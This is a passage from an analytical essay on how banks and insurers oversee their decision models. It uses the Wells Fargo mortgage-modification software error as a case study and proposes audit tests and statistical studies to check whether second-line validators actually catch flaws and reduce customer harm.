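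The figure of 200 can't show how common the failings are without the number of firms the FCA examined. Failings also differ greatly in severity, from a missing policy document to a model that refuses valid claims. The FCA chose its examples to teach firms something, so they are unlikely to be typical. Still, supervisors can see inside firms in a way that survey researchers can't, so an example of a second line that failed to challenge a model is stronger evidence than another firm's assurance that it has a second line.

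LawFuel advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the FCA's examples and be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Firms should do this, but they could easily end up with a large spreadsheet that marks every use as compliant. A board would learn more by asking for one case in which the comparison led someone to change a system.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage software

Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, used software to decide whether borrowers who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for easier terms. The software used incorrect lawyers' fees for foreclosure in its calculation, so it rejected some borrowers who qualified.

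In a quarterly filing in August 2018, the bank disclosed that it had wrongly refused or failed to offer a modification to about 625 customers between April 2010 and October 2015, when it corrected the error. It later foreclosed on about 400 of them. The bank set aside $8 million for compensation, or about $12,800 for each of the 625. Three months after the filing, it reported that related errors had lasted until April 2018 and raised the totals to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

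The error came from ordinary software, not machine learning, and anyone with the right figures could have repeated the calculation. That should have made it easier to find, and each of the three lines of defence had an opportunity to do so.

The mortgage staff, who dealt with the borrowers, were in the first line. The bank must have had bills from the lawyers who handled its foreclosures, and somebody who compared a few of them with the fees in the software might have noticed the difference. But an employee who saw only the word "ineligible" on a screen would have had no reason to look, and a borrower who didn't know how the bank calculated eligibility could hardly complain about the formula.

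The second line should have repeated the calculation independently. If the bank refused 100,000 borrowers over the period, 870 of them wrongly, a random sample of 100 refusals would have had only a 58% chance of including an error, and a sample of 300 would have had a 93% chance. The reviewers would also have had to work out the correct fee themselves, because checking that the software had followed its own figures would have revealed no errors, however many files they opened. A better test would have been to compare the fees in the software with actual bills from each state, because this doesn't depend on a sample happening to include a wrongly refused borrower.

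Validators may never have seen the software. Software that checks eligibility can look like an administrative tool, so a firm may leave it off its list of models, much as an insurer might leave a regression off its AI register.

Internal audit had its best opportunity in October 2015, when the bank corrected an error that had affected customers' homes. After such a correction, an auditor should ask who was harmed, whether anyone has told them, and whether the same mistake exists elsewhere in the software. The bank did not disclose the error for almost three years, and related errors were still affecting customers for most of that time.

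Outside supervisors did not protect these borrowers either. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, had put Wells Fargo's mortgage servicing under a formal order in 2011 because of poor foreclosure practices. In May 2016 it lifted the order and fined the bank $70 million for complying too slowly, but some of the software errors were still in place. This counts against the view that adding outside supervisors as a fourth line of defence would solve the problem.

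In 2021 the OCC fined the bank another $250 million over its programme for helping struggling mortgage borrowers. It blamed the bank's failure to detect inaccurate decisions in time partly on inadequate controls and insufficient independent oversight. The following year the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank had improperly denied thousands of mortgage modifications and had known of the problem for years. The bank settled without admitting the findings. If the Bureau is right, better detection would not have been enough, because people who already knew about the errors did not correct them.

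The public record doesn't show exactly what the bank's validators and auditors knew about this software. However, the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 on a different scandal, in which staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. Their report described risk officers who were a second line on the organisation chart but answered mainly to the heads of the businesses they were supposed to check.

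### Testing whether the second line challenges anything

Boards and supervisors already know how to find out whether the structure exists. They need different evidence for the other two questions.

| Question | Main evidence so far | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the structure exist? | Surveys and supervisors' reviews | Little more needed |
| Does the second line change decisions? | Interviews and inquiries after failures | Records of objections, planted flaws and comparisons with raw data |
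| Do customers suffer fewer errors? | Individual scandals | Error rates from random samples, compared between firms or over time |

Internal audit can collect most of the evidence on challenge, and should start with the record of objections. Suppose the imaginary insurer's second line reviewed 50 launches and model changes in two years and blocked none. If 5% of proposals deserved blocking, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the 50 did. The record is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers were inattentive.

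The auditor then reads the files. If the second line raised 120 objections, of which 96 asked for better documents and 6 changed how the model treated customers, the reviewers are mostly editing documents. The auditor also has to compare the first version of each proposal with the final one, because good challenge often happens in a conversation before anyone submits a form. A claims director who drops a bad idea after a phone call from the chief risk officer leaves no objection to count. The board shouldn't set a target for objections, because the count misses these conversations and validators could meet the target by raising trivial points.

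Tests with planted flaws give more direct evidence, because they work on validators as well as underwriters. With the chief risk officer's agreement, an auditor can take a retired version of the motor-claims model, have an outside expert add ten flaws, and submit it for validation with a normal deadline. One flaw might be training data that include information from after the claim was settled, which makes the model look more accurate than it will be in use. Another might be a set of test cases with no electric cars. If the validators find six of the ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 30% to over 80%, so the auditor should repeat the test before drawing firm conclusions. Even a single test is useful if it shows that a validator approved a model with an obvious flaw.

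The insurer can also estimate how many real flaws its validators miss by having two teams examine the same model separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws. Its 10 flaws would then be half of a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 probably remain. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, which is quite likely for a model built on faulty data.

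An auditor can also test for the problem Zhivitskaya describes, that the second line sees only what the first line shows it. The auditor picks a month, takes the raw claims data directly from the computer system, and recalculates the figures that the claims department reported to the validators. If the department reported that 1% of fast payments were too low and the auditor finds 4%, the validators' only mistake may have been to trust the report, and they need their own access to the data.

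For each error that reached customers, the auditor should also record who noticed it first and how long that took. Suppose the insurer recorded 40 such errors in a year. The business noticed 14, the second line 6 and audit 2, so the insurer's own staff found only 55%, and customers, journalists or regulators noticed the other 18. The dates matter as much as the count, because a firm may discover an error in March but not tell anyone with the power to stop the model until September. Both measures cover only errors that somebody eventually found, so the insurer should read them alongside its blind reviews of random files.

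### Measuring whether customers suffer fewer errors

A firm or a supervisor could test parts of the arrangement by varying them, though assigning some insurers to have no second line would be neither ethical nor practical. For example, an insurer introducing deeper validation usually can't do it for every model at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare wrong decisions by the models that have had the new review with wrong decisions by the models still waiting. Experienced staff would measure the errors by reassessing random cases without knowing which group they came from.

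Few firms could do this alone, because it would take too many cases. Suppose ordinary validation leaves 8% of decisions wrong and deeper validation would cut this to 6%. If every decision were independent, a study would need about 2,550 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten models per group, with 255 cases from each, would supply them. But decisions by the same model are not independent, since a bad model makes many mistakes. If models' true error rates typically differ from the average by 2.5 percentage points, the study needs about 35 models in each group, or nearly 18,000 cases in total. At 20 minutes a case, reassessing them would take almost 6,000 hours. Measuring each model before and after the change would reduce the number needed, but the study would still be more realistic for a group of firms than for a single insurer.

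Studying a change in regulation would be cheaper. Canada's Guideline E-23, for example, will cover insurers for the first time from May 2027, and researchers could measure the rate of wrong decisions at insurers and banks before and after that date. If the rate fell by 3 percentage points at insurers and by 1 point at banks, the extra 2 points might be due to the new rules. The comparison would be imperfect, because the guideline also changes the rules for banks, and both kinds of firm will be buying better models at the same time. Researchers would also have to start collecting data before May 2027, unless the firms have kept files complete enough to measure the earlier error rate afterwards.

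Complaints are a poor measure of error, for the same reasons that appeals are. For example, if a better second line makes refusal letters clearer, complaints may rise even as errors fall.

Supervisors are in the best position to collect better evidence. In their next survey, the Bank of England and the FCA could ask how many AI launches the second line had blocked or changed, and whether the firm had measured its error rate on a random sample of refusals. They could then ask the firms that had measured it to use a common method. Firms would dislike publishing the results, because an insurer that looks hard for its mistakes will seem worse than one that doesn't, so the regulators would probably have to keep individual results confidential and publish only the totals.
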